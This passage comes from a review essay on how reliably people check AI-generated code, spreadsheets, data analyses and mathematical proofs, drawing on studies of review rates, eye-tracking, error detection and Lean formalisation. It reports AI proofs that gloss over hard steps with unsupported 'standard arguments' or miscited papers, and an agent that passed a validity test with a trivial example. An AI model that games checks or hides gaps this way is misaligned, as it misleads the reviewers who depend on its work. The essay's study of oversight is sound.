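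People review a much smaller share of pull requests from accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of them in three months. They reviewed fewer than 30% of these pull requests, compared with about 50% in early 2024. The share was about 40% among projects that were active throughout.

More encouragingly, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the steady rate of about 14% for human-written ones by early 2026. This is consistent with the fall in comments, since a reviewer can approve 1,000 lines without writing anything. In 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 21.5% for pull requests by people. Agents' work received either more or less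 independent review than people's, depending on whether that developer was counted as a reviewer.

Public projects may not reflect practice inside AI companies, where some people have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether people read code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. They tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners reviewing four short Python files. People had written all the code, but a label attributed some passages to an invented AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so the researchers could compare how people read the same code with and without the label.

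Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. The difference was negligible for simple code but reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a complicated passage of 25 lines. Many said they had reviewed the AI's code more thoroughly. However, their eyes moved in jumps of the same length with or without the label, which Khojah and colleagues take to mean they read no more closely. The label also highlighted the passage on screen, so some of the extra time may be due to the highlighting rather than beliefs about AI.

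It is unclear whether the extra time was useful, because the researchers did not measure how many people found the faults planted in the files. Longer looks could mean deeper thought, and Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who spent more time looking at buggy code found more bugs. But longer looks could equally mean that people were puzzled or distrustful. Experiments by Dissanayake and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues did measure detection in AI-written code, and the results were discouraging, though Wen and colleagues' reviewers judged whole programs rather than diffs.

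Practice might help reviewers catch bugs. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a teaching platform that inserts small, realistic bugs into AI-generated code so that students have to inspect and repair it. Professional teams could do something similar, which would also give them a running estimate of the share of bugs they catch. They would need a reliable way to remove the inserted bugs afterwards.

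The label in the eye-tracking experiment also contained the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used that prompt. Seven of them treated it as a requirement, and some looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they matched. Showing the prompt is an easy way to give reviewers some of the intent that a diff leaves out, but the prompt contains only what the developer thought to ask for. In the shop example, the prompt would probably have been "store discounts as fractions", and both edits in the diff do that.

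## Tables, spreadsheets and data analyses

A table of results doesn't show the rows that the agent filtered out or the calculations behind the remaining numbers, much as a diff doesn't show the code that the agent didn't change.

Some errors are easy to see in a table, such as a blank cell, a value ten times larger than its neighbours, or a heading in tonnes above figures in kilograms. A reader can also add up a column to check its total, or look up a value in the source. These checks don't show how the author selected the rows, how a formula produced a value, or what a heading such as "active customers" means.

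### A correct total of the wrong rows

Suppose a shop asks an AI agent how much it refunded in November. Its records contain four refunds:

| Order | Date of order | Date of refund | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 28 October | 4 November | $120 |
| 102 | 3 November | 9 November | $40 |
| 103 | 12 November | 20 November | $75 |
| 104 | 25 November | 2 December | $60 |

The agent selects rows by the date of the order instead of the date of the refund, and delivers this:

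| Order | Refund |
|---|---|
| 102 | $40 |
| 103 | $75 |
| 104 | $60 |
| **Total** | **$175** |

The column adds up to $175, every amount matches the records, and no cell is blank. But the shop refunded $235 in November. The agent included order 104, which belongs to December, and left out order 101.

A column of refund dates would expose the first mistake, because "2 December" would look odd in a table about November. It wouldn't expose the second, because order 101 isn't in the table. The reader can find that one only by seeing the filter ("ordered between 1 and 30 November") or comparing the total with an independent figure, such as the refunds on the shop's bank statement.

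Panko (2007) points out in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* that most spreadsheets go well beyond anything people used to calculate by hand, so there is usually no known answer to test them against. Many people instead ask a colleague whether the numbers look reasonable. Panko knows of no evidence that this catches even the most serious errors, and in the shop's case $175 looks as reasonable as $235.

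### How many errors inspectors find

Most of the evidence on finding errors in spreadsheets predates AI agents and concerns spreadsheets that people built. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews this evidence and reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. At that rate, someone inspecting a spreadsheet with five errors has about an 8% chance of finding them all (0.6⁵).

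The average conceals large differences between kinds of error. In a 2004 experiment by Anderson, 65 people with an average of nearly seven years' spreadsheet experience looked for 15 planted errors. Anderson also ran 11 auditing programs on the same spreadsheet. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, give the results, including these:

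| Planted error | Detection rate, people | Detection rate, software |
|---|---|---|
| Formula omits a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Formula covers the wrong range of cells | 57% | 9% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Formula sums values that it shouldn't | 17% | 0% |
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Average of all 15 | 37% | 27% |

A number stored as text can look just like any other number, yet a sum may skip it. Software easily detects numbers stored as text, but it can't determine whether a sum makes sense.

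Aurigemma and Panko suspected that planted errors make error-detecting software look better than it is, because experimenters tend to plant the kinds of error that it is designed to detect. They used 44 spreadsheets in which students had made 97 errors of their own while projecting a company's income. Other students, each inspecting one spreadsheet, found 56% of the errors, including 69% of the *execution errors*, where the author had the right formula in mind but entered it wrongly, and 48% of the *planning errors*, where the author entered the formula as intended but it was the wrong one. The shop's filter is a planning error, as were most of the errors in these spreadsheets. Two error-flagging tools gave a useful warning in only 5 of 970 opportunities. The researchers did not test the tools' ability to draw maps of a spreadsheet, which might have helped more.

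Language models can do better than those tools. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) gave 20 models a spreadsheet with 12 planted errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12 and GPT-4o mini found 2. Several models missed formulas that left out fixed costs. Models from late 2026 would probably score higher, but even a model that read every formula correctly couldn't determine which date the shop meant unless someone supplied the question with the table.

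People also struggle to detect omissions. Panko describes the detection rate as very low, especially when the spreadsheet's author has misunderstood the situation. The omitted variable in Anderson's experiment was an exception, perhaps because it still appeared elsewhere on the sheet, whereas a cost that the author forgot altogether would not.

In one of the experiments that Panko reviews, experience with spreadsheets made inspectors faster but no better at finding errors. Working in groups helped more. In Panko's own 1999 experiment, individuals found 63% of the errors and teams of three found 83%, and most of the gain came from the errors that were hardest for individuals to find. If team members had missed errors independently of each other, a team would have found about 95% (1 − 0.37³), so some errors must have been hard for everyone.

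The team members may not need to meet. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) pooled the results of people who had each inspected a spreadsheet alone, using every possible group of three, and arrived at an error-detection rate of 81%. According to the same paper, the gain in Panko's experiment also came only from pooling what individuals had already found.

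Panko argues that people are badly overconfident about spreadsheets because they remember the errors they fixed but don't know how many they missed. His examples mostly concern people who build spreadsheets. In one unpublished study, developers often said they had spent "so much time" testing their spreadsheet that they didn't see how it could contain an error. The same reasoning should apply to inspectors, and it fits the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which programmers who missed silent defects were highly confident.

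### One spreadsheet in five formats

If a table hides its formulas, showing them ought to help people find errors. Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996), in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, tested this with 113 MBA students, who searched a one-page spreadsheet for eight planted errors. Four groups saw it on paper or on a screen, with or without its formulas. A fifth group got a printout with each formula in small type directly under its result.

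Students found about half of the errors, and those who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the numbers. The students with formulas may not have read them, or the spreadsheet may have been small enough to recalculate by hand. Putting each formula under its result didn't help students find more errors either, though it seemed to reduce false alarms. Fewer false alarms would mean that students were better at telling correct results from errors, but this finding comes from an exploratory analysis.

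Students working on paper found more errors than those using a screen, but took longer. Screens have improved greatly since 1996, so the advantage of paper may have shrunk. The result on formulas is more relevant to AI outputs, because it suggests that reviewers won't necessarily use information added to a table.

This experiment compared versions of one table. Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers catch more errors when the same AI-written findings are presented as a table rather than as prose, so the evidence that tables are easier to check is still mainly examples, such as Qian and Ge's mismatched test data.

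### Checking figures that an AI extracted

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied a simpler task, comparing one figure with its source. In the study, 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table from a company's report, a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and, at the bottom, the rules for what counted as a correct figure. (Scope 3 covers a company's indirect emissions other than those from purchased electricity.) The researchers wrote the statements themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made with such tables.

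| Error in the AI's figure | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right number from the wrong year or scope | About 77% |
| Number that breaks one of the rules | 31% |

Participants missed nearly one in five wrong digits, even though the source was already on the screen and checking took little effort. They also missed most violations of the rules, which they could read as they worked. Checking one correct figure required knowing two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Each of these percentages is based on very few tables, so part of the differences may be due to the difficulty of particular tables.

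Beck and colleagues randomly varied three conditions. One was whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, which tested whether first impressions lasted. Another was a bonus of £0.75, offered to half the participants, for being among the most accurate 10%. Neither of these two conditions made a meaningful difference to how people judged the remaining seven figures.

The third condition did affect the results. Half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to enter a value accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other characteristics of the participants. The extra work had mainly made people more willing to accept the AI's suggestions.

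Many review systems have the same imbalance, since approving takes one click and rejecting requires an explanation. Where a missed error does more harm than a false alarm, this encourages reviewers to make the more harmful mistake. Beck and colleagues suggest having some people judge the figures and others correct the rejected ones. Asking reviewers to mark the source cell when they approve a figure might also even out the effort, but the experiment didn't test that.

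Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more negative views missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they raised more false alarms. The experiment probably exaggerates how useful their scepticism would be in practice, because four of the seven figures that counted were wrong, so rejecting a figure was correct more often than it would be with a mostly accurate AI. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

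### How analysts check a whole analysis

Checking an analysis is harder than checking one figure, because an error can enter at any step between the data and the result. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 people with data analysis experience check answers from an AI assistant. Participants could read the assistant's explanation and code, and sort and filter the original data, the result and intermediate tables the researchers had prepared for each major step. The researchers recorded 52 checks, 39 of them on analyses with errors.

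In 41 of the 52 cases, participants began by reading the AI's explanation or code to see what it had done, often glancing at the data to confirm a step. In 17 of the 31 cases where they noticed a possible problem, they turned to the data next. For example, when the assistant listed the five top-rated Nivea products in a shop's catalogue, one participant noticed that it had ignored a separate brand, "Nivea Men", and filtered the original data to investigate.

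Familiar checks could also mislead. In another task, the assistant calculated percentages that added up to 100 within each genre of show, when they should have added up to 100 within each language. Someone who checked the totals could have been reassured or alarmed, depending on whether they added up the rows or the columns.

One participant approved a wrong answer after a fairly thorough check. The question was how many items bought in November were returned, and the assistant had counted units instead of distinct products. The participant went through the original data by hand, but used the assistant's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be. The two results matched because both contained the same mistake. Analysts can reduce this risk by deciding what the answer should count before they read the AI's explanation or code.

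Participants used the intermediate tables about as often as they used the original data and the result. But everyone had access to the intermediate tables, so the study can't show how many more errors people catch with them than without them.

### Tools that show formulas and steps

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) tests Pista, an Excel add-in in which an AI agent pauses whenever it changes data or calculations. At each pause, the user sees an explanation, the formula and the cells it affects, and can ask questions or edit the step. If the shop had used a tool like this, the filter on order dates could have appeared as a separate step. Sixteen people did one task with Pista and another with a version of the agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

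| Average per session | Pista | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems detected | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Task requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Points covered when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

Participants understood the agent's work better with Pista, and the difference is statistically significant. The evidence that they caught more errors is much weaker. The difference in the number of problems they detected is small for a study of 16 people, and the count includes problems that the tool itself pointed out. The researchers planted no errors, so the detection rate is unknown. Only six participants used the display of formulas, which again suggests that people often ignore information when looking at it takes effort.

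Trust rose more clearly than performance did. One participant trusted Pista enough that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. Less thorough checking saves time if the steps really are easier to judge, but it could cancel out any gain in detecting errors.

Tools that colour a spreadsheet by risk may encourage the same response. For *Auditing spreadsheets* (2016), Schalkwijk, Hermans and colleagues showed eight auditors a presentation of PerfectXL, a tool that maps the links between sheets and highlights risky formulas. Most liked the maps, and half had doubts about the risk ratings. One said, "When you see a sheet that is green, then it will be correct." But green only means that the software found no errors, and Aurigemma and Panko's results show that this can be weak evidence that a sheet is correct.

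Some evidence from practice supports maps. When Powell, Baker and Lawson inspected 50 spreadsheets from real organisations, maps revealed 43% of the errors they found, and reading the remaining formulas revealed 18%. But they used the software first, so there were fewer errors left to find by reading, and they don't know how many errors they missed.

Tables and formulas are sometimes not enough, because the reviewer needs to see what the numbers describe. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) observed ten biologists using Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for scientific analysis, on their own tissue images. Software outlines each cell in an image and then measures it, so a bad outline puts a wrong value in the table that later steps depend on. One biologist asked the agent to check the outlines and got charts and counts of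 suspicious cells, but wanted to see the cells themselves with the outlines on top.

All ten biologists examined images to judge the agent's work, and four opened their data in napari, a separate image viewer. One of those four changed scripts and settings and got a working view 24 minutes after the first attempt failed. Much of the effort in that check went into getting the evidence into a form the biologist could inspect.

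## Written proofs and machine-checked proofs

A written proof is supposed to show how its conclusion follows from its assumptions, whereas a table of results can leave out the calculations behind it. In practice, authors skip steps they expect readers to fill in, and a skipped step can contain an error. A formal proof includes every step because a computer has to check it, but it can be far too long for anyone to read.

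### How people judge written proofs

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked the eyes of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students as they judged six short proofs. Three of the proofs contained clear mistakes. One was meant to show that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too. The writer assumed that n² is a multiple of 3 and then wrote n = 3m without justification, although this was the claim to be proved. All 12 mathematicians rejected this argument, but 11 of the 18 students accepted it. The mathematicians also rejected the other two flawed proofs. Across all three, the students accepted the flawed proof in 28 of 54 judgements (52%), about the rate expected from guessing.

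The two groups took about the same time overall, but students spent 55% of their viewing time on formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians, who looked longer at the words connecting the formulas. The mathematicians' eyes also moved between lines more often (79 times per proof against 53), mostly between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock examined one proof in more detail and found that the mathematicians looked back much more where a line needed a reason that the proof did not give. The students had read the faulty lines too, so they seem to have missed the errors because they did not recognise them. They did less to work out whether each line followed from the one before.

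Mathematicians often say they skim a proof for its structure before checking it line by line. In this experiment, they first looked at the last line about halfway through their reading time, which is much too late for a skim. One mathematician said afterwards that she usually scans a proof first, but her eye movements showed otherwise. The proofs were short, so there may have been little structure to skim for, but Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, found no sign of skimming when mathematicians read research papers either. An organisation that asks reviewers how they check their work may therefore get an inaccurate answer.

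Asking people to check a proof may not change how they read it. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences in eye movements between readers checking proofs and readers trying to understand them, though readers could think differently while looking at the same lines. By contrast, an instruction to look for security problems had a large effect on code reviewers, perhaps because it named a kind of error.

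Readers can also reject a flawed proof without finding the flaw. *How mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof* (Weber, 2008) describes a study in which 13 mathematics students judged a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two of them had a legitimate mathematical reason. The detection rate was 46% if every rejection counts, but 15% if only rejections with a legitimate reason count.

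### When experts disagree

The mathematicians in the eye-tracking experiment agreed on the three proofs with clear mistakes but split 7 to 5, 5 to 7 and 6 to 6 on the others. They split evenly over a short argument about the integral of 1/x. Some objected that its author used properties of the number e without saying how e and the logarithm were defined. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the reader allows the author to assume.

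In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one short argument from undergraduate calculus, and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Most of those who accepted the argument didn't change their minds when the researchers showed them another mathematician's objection, which suggests that they had a different standard of proof and hadn't merely overlooked a problem.

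This disagreement has limits. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one but largely agreed about typical proofs. A detection rate for written proofs is therefore meaningful only if experts agree that the errors are errors.

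### Proofs written by AI

Research-level proofs by AI systems are much harder to judge than these short examples. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Thirty experts refereed the 39 solutions, with at least two assigned to each. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution needed no more than minor revisions.

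The referees often found that solutions covered routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest ones. Some solutions attributed a key claim to "standard arguments" without giving them, or cited papers that did not contain the result. A reader who took the detail as a sign of care would be most misled at the steps that most needed checking. Abouzaid said one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions", according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

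Graders can also agree that a proof fails but disagree about why. In *IMProofBench* (2025), several people independently graded AI answers to 18 research-level questions. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the answer contained incorrect logic. The usual graders, who know their own questions better, might agree more often.

Klowden and Tao (2026) argue in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that experienced mathematicians partly rely on a proof's "smell", an impression they form before checking the steps. A good sign is a clear account of where the difficulty lies and how the argument overcomes it. They worry that AI trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which resemble good human writing but give little insight.

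Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, adds that authors usually leave traces where they found a proof difficult, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. These traces show readers where to slow down. AI polish can remove them along with the typos, making the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. The Atlassian experiment showed that polish can reduce criticism of a business proposal, but Tao's point is about where readers look within a text. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving mathematicians the same proof with and without such traces.

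*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who feels "far less motivated" to read an AI-written paper properly because a model may hide any gap in the argument. This distrust would make him unlikely to accept a bad proof, but it might also lead him to ignore a good one.

Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of AI-written proofs with human verdicts, said they found errors faster and more accurately once they could see an AI-written summary of possible problems. However, this is the judges' own impression, and mathematicians' impressions of how they read were unreliable in the eye-tracking experiment.

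### Laying out a proof as a hierarchy

In *How to Write a Proof* (1995), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed a layout meant to make skipped steps visible. The proof's writer numbers every step and puts its proof directly beneath it, as a list of smaller steps if necessary. Readers can skip the details of any step they find obvious and go down a level to check one they doubt.

One of the flawed proofs from the eye-tracking experiment shows how this could help. The theorem is that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, as 5 and 13 do. Here is the argument in Lamport's style, with simplified numbering:

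```
Assume:  p1, ..., pn are all the primes that leave remainder 1.
Prove:   This is impossible.

1. Let a = p1 × ... × pn + 4. Then a leaves remainder 1.
   1.1  The product p1 × ... × pn leaves remainder 1.
        Proof: Each factor does, and multiplying such numbers
        always gives another one.
   1.2  Adding 4 does not change the remainder.
2. Some prime that leaves remainder 1 divides a.
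   2.1  Every number above 1 that leaves remainder 1 has a
        prime factor that also does.
        Proof:
   2.2  Apply step 2.1 to a.
3. None of p1, ..., pn divides a.
   Proof: Each divides the product but does not divide 4.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other.
   Proof: The list p1, ..., pn was complete.
```

Step 2.1 appears in the original proof as a fact, without justification, and 8 of the 18 students accepted the argument. The layout leaves an obvious gap where the proof of step 2.1 should be, and a reader who tries to fill it may soon find that the step is false. If 5 were the only prime on the list, a would be 5 + 4 = 9, whose only prime factor, 3, leaves a remainder of 3. The argument therefore fails, although the theorem is true.

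The layout also shows which earlier steps each conclusion depends on, but it can't ensure that the author justifies each step. A model could follow the layout by writing "by standard arguments" under step 2.1 without proving anything, and the step might then look better supported than it did in prose.

There is little evidence on whether structured layouts help people find errors. In the experiment by Lim, Shin and Hong, people located about as many planted errors in solutions divided into ordered subproblems as in solutions written as plain steps, but they raised more false alarms with the subproblems. This is only weak evidence against Lamport's layout, which, unlike the subproblems, requires a separate justification for each step.

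Inglis and Alcock suggest stating more of the reasons that connect the lines of a proof, so that readers would only have to judge them. They also warn that readers who never have to supply a reason may think less about the argument, and that details that help a beginner could distract an expert. They did not test either effect.

AI-written proofs may already be moving towards smaller steps, at least in elementary mathematics. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports on three models that proved all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. A standard English translation of Euclid averages 314 words per proof, while the models averaged between 375 and 702. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions and other basic principles, compared with 13% in Euclid, where proofs rely more on earlier theorems. This approach may make each step easier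 to verify, but it also gives the reader more steps and can hide the main idea. The researchers did not test which effect matters more to readers.

### What a proof checker checks

Lean is both a language for writing proofs and a program that checks them. The author, now often an AI agent, puts a theorem and its proof in a file. Lean expands any shortcuts in the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the *kernel* tests whether each step follows the rules of logic. Because the kernel checks the expanded steps, it rejects a wrong one whether the mistake came from the author or from a faulty shortcut.

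| Part | What it is | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal statement | The theorem and the definitions it uses | A person |
| Proof | The steps that lead to the theorem | The kernel |
| List of axioms | Everything the proof assumes without proof | A person, usually at a glance |
| Kernel | The program that checks the steps | Its developers and users, or a second kernel |

The list of axioms matters because an author can cheat or leave work unfinished. If an author writes "sorry" in place of a proof, Lean accepts the step with a warning, and the gap shows up in the list. An extra axiom that assumed the theorem itself would also show up there. Most proofs in Lean need at most three standard axioms, which mathematicians accept as part of ordinary mathematics.

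*Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (Clason, Helin and colleagues, 2026) compares proofs checked in Lean with the 1976 proof of the four colour theorem. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced that theorem to almost 2,000 cases and had a computer check them, so accepting the proof meant trusting a program written for that one purpose. Lean users all rely on the same checker, which many people have examined for years, so they don't need to trust the author of any particular proof.

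Formal proofs used to require years of expert work, but AI has greatly reduced that work. In October 2026, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts, fewer than half of them with Lean proofs. Clason and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, an average result took about three hours of computation, including finding the proof.

Human review hasn't sped up to match AI proof-writing. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and took another 17 to write and check it in Lean. When Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote later that month, mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page report. They still had to check, among other things, that the Lean statement matched the mathematical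 claim.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel can't tell whether a theorem is the one its author had in mind. Klowden and Tao illustrate this with Fermat's last theorem, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Suppose an AI states the theorem using Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, and then proves it false:

```lean
theorem fermat_is_false :
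    ¬ ∀ n a b c : ℕ, n > 2 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by
  intro h
  exact h 3 0 1 1 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The symbols ¬ and ∀ mean "it is not true that" and "for all". The last line gives the counterexample n = 3, a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1, which works because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The proof is valid, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, while Fermat's theorem is about positive whole numbers. A reviewer could compare the statement with a textbook word for word and still miss the error, because many textbooks also write "natural numbers" but start them at 1.

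An impossible assumption can do even more damage. Any claim about every whole number that is both above 7 and below 5 is true, because there are no such numbers. A formal theorem with contradictory assumptions is easy to prove for the same reason and just as empty, but the contradiction can be harder to notice because it may be spread over several definitions.

A statement can also be correct but incomplete. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026), one participant had to find every whole number x for which 12x leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 15, written 12x ≡ 9 (mod 15). The participant proved that every solution has the form 5n + 2 but did not prove that every such number is a solution. A human grader marked the answer wrong for this reason, although the proof of the first part was correct.

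### Wrong statements in a library for inverse problems

Clason and colleagues found similar errors in AutoIP, a Lean library that AI agents wrote for them. It covers inverse problems, which involve working back from measurements to their cause, such as recovering a sharp photograph from a blurred one. The researchers wrote the definitions and theorems in ordinary mathematical language, and the agents translated them into Lean and proved the theorems.

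According to one lemma, if a space V has more dimensions than a finite-dimensional space U, then V contains a direction at right angles to everything in U. The agents measured dimension with a standard Lean function that returns 0 for any infinite-dimensional space. Lean requires every function to return a value, so programmers choose an arbitrary "junk value" where no sensible one exists. As a result, the formal condition "U has fewer dimensions than V" could never hold for an infinite-dimensional V. The formal lemma therefore left out a case that the original covered. To notice the omission, a reader would have had to know the function's junk value.

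To catch empty statements, the authors had a program generate two tasks for each statement. AI agents had to prove that its assumptions hold in some example and fail in another. This check would not have caught the weak lemma, because its assumptions hold for many finite-dimensional spaces. But it did expose a problem in a published theorem on *regularisation*, a family of methods for solving inverse problems from noisy measurements.

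The theorem assumed a bound on a method's error and required the same method to satisfy arbitrarily tight versions of that bound. When the true answer is zero, this forces the error to be zero, so the method would have to return exactly zero for any data that noise alone could have produced. Tikhonov regularisation, one of the best-known methods, returns zero only when the data are exactly zero, so the theorem could not apply to it in any realistic case. A standard textbook nevertheless states that the assumption holds for every method it considers, and Clason's own lecture notes use the theorem to prove that Tikhonov regularisation works, a true conclusion for which that proof is invalid.

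The test almost failed to expose the faulty theorem. At first, an agent satisfied it with a trivial example in which there was nothing to measure, and nobody noticed. The authors later required non-trivial examples, and this was the only theorem for which the agents could not supply one. Meanwhile, without using the faulty theorem, the agents had proved in Lean that the regularisation methods work. Anyone who took those formal proofs as confirmation of the written ones would have been wrong, because the agents had reached the same conclusions with a different argument.

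The form of the library seems to have affected reviews too. In the first version, files held several statements together with their proofs. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 224 statements and judged that 17 did not match the original mathematics. The authors then gave each statement its own file, so that a reviewer could compare it with the original without reading proofs. In three later rounds, each covering more than 200 statements, Claude Opus 5.5 reported one mismatch in total. The authors partly credit the new layout, but the reviewer was also a newer model, and the library had changed between reviews. These are AI verdicts, so they don't show how many mismatches remain. By November 2026, AI had reviewed every statement, while the authors had read every definition that constructs a new object but only 25 of the 51 theorems that the library states in Lean.

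### How much a person still has to read

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much a reviewer still had to read to check ten mathematical results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs took up 20.6 MB and the files stating the theorems took up 55.6 KB, so a reviewer who trusts Lean's kernel to check the proofs has to read only about 0.26% of the material. OpenAI had also put the statements in separate files, used only the three standard axioms, and made it possible to check the proofs with a second kernel.

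Reviewing the statements is harder than the small file size makes it look, because they contain 218 purpose-built definitions. Many people have examined and used the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, but a new definition has had no such scrutiny, even if it has a familiar name. The statement of one result, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, is 223 lines long and contains 22 new definitions. A reviewer needs to know both Lean and the relevant area of mathematics, and few people do.

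The more definitions a statement relies on, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. As a rough calculation, if each definition had a 99.5% chance of being right, and mistakes were unrelated, the chance that all 22 in the Connes statement were right would be about 90%. The chance that all 218 were right would be only about 34%. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, even if this makes the statement files longer.

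They also argue that no program could take over the comparison entirely. Before a machine could check that a formal statement matches an informal question, someone would have to write the question formally, and the same doubt would arise about that version. This rules out a mathematical guarantee, but an AI can still make a useful judgement, as a human reviewer does. OpenAI describes the August statements in its records as "agent-reviewed". Experience with AutoIP suggests that such reviews find some errors and miss others.

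Formal checking also removes a safeguard that ordinary reading provides. Kallel and El Louadi point out that someone who follows a proof line by line has to understand the objects in it and so partly checks the statement as well. Anyone who read the proof that Fermat's last theorem is false would see the 0 in the counterexample, but a reviewer who read only the theorem and relied on the kernel to check the proof could easily miss the mistake.

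### What human reviewers made of OpenAI's ten results

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines 18 human assessments that together cover all ten August results. No confirmed mathematical error in a main result survived further scrutiny. This is encouraging, but the assessments differ in depth, and some reviewers accepted difficult steps without deriving them again. The proofs contained no planted errors, so the reviewers' detection rate is unknown. Sienicki and Sienicki also organised the review project and contributed to it, so their audit is not independent.

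For the eighth result, one reviewer asked for minor revisions and another for major ones. The second reviewer found no error but thought some passages were too compressed to verify. The First Proof referees similarly found that AI solutions gave too little detail at the hardest steps. The kernel had already checked a formal proof of this result, so the reviewer's doubts were about gaps in the written argument rather than whether the theorem was true.

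One reviewer thought they had found an error in the sixth result. A formula had a bar over an event to show the chance that it would not happen, but the software that extracted text from the PDF dropped the bar, which turned the chance of failure into the chance of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it after looking at the original page.

Within a day, a critique of OpenAI's counterexample to Connes's conjecture claimed that its groups failed a condition the conjecture requires. The critique looked machine-written, and the institution it named seemed to exist only as a website. Kallel and El Louadi describe the objection as one that reading the formal statement cannot settle, but they also report that the statement includes the condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has already checked that the groups satisfy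 it, and any remaining doubt should concern the other definitions. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a researcher outside OpenAI, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, has since found another counterexample. The conjecture would therefore be false even if OpenAI's statement had a flaw.

### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

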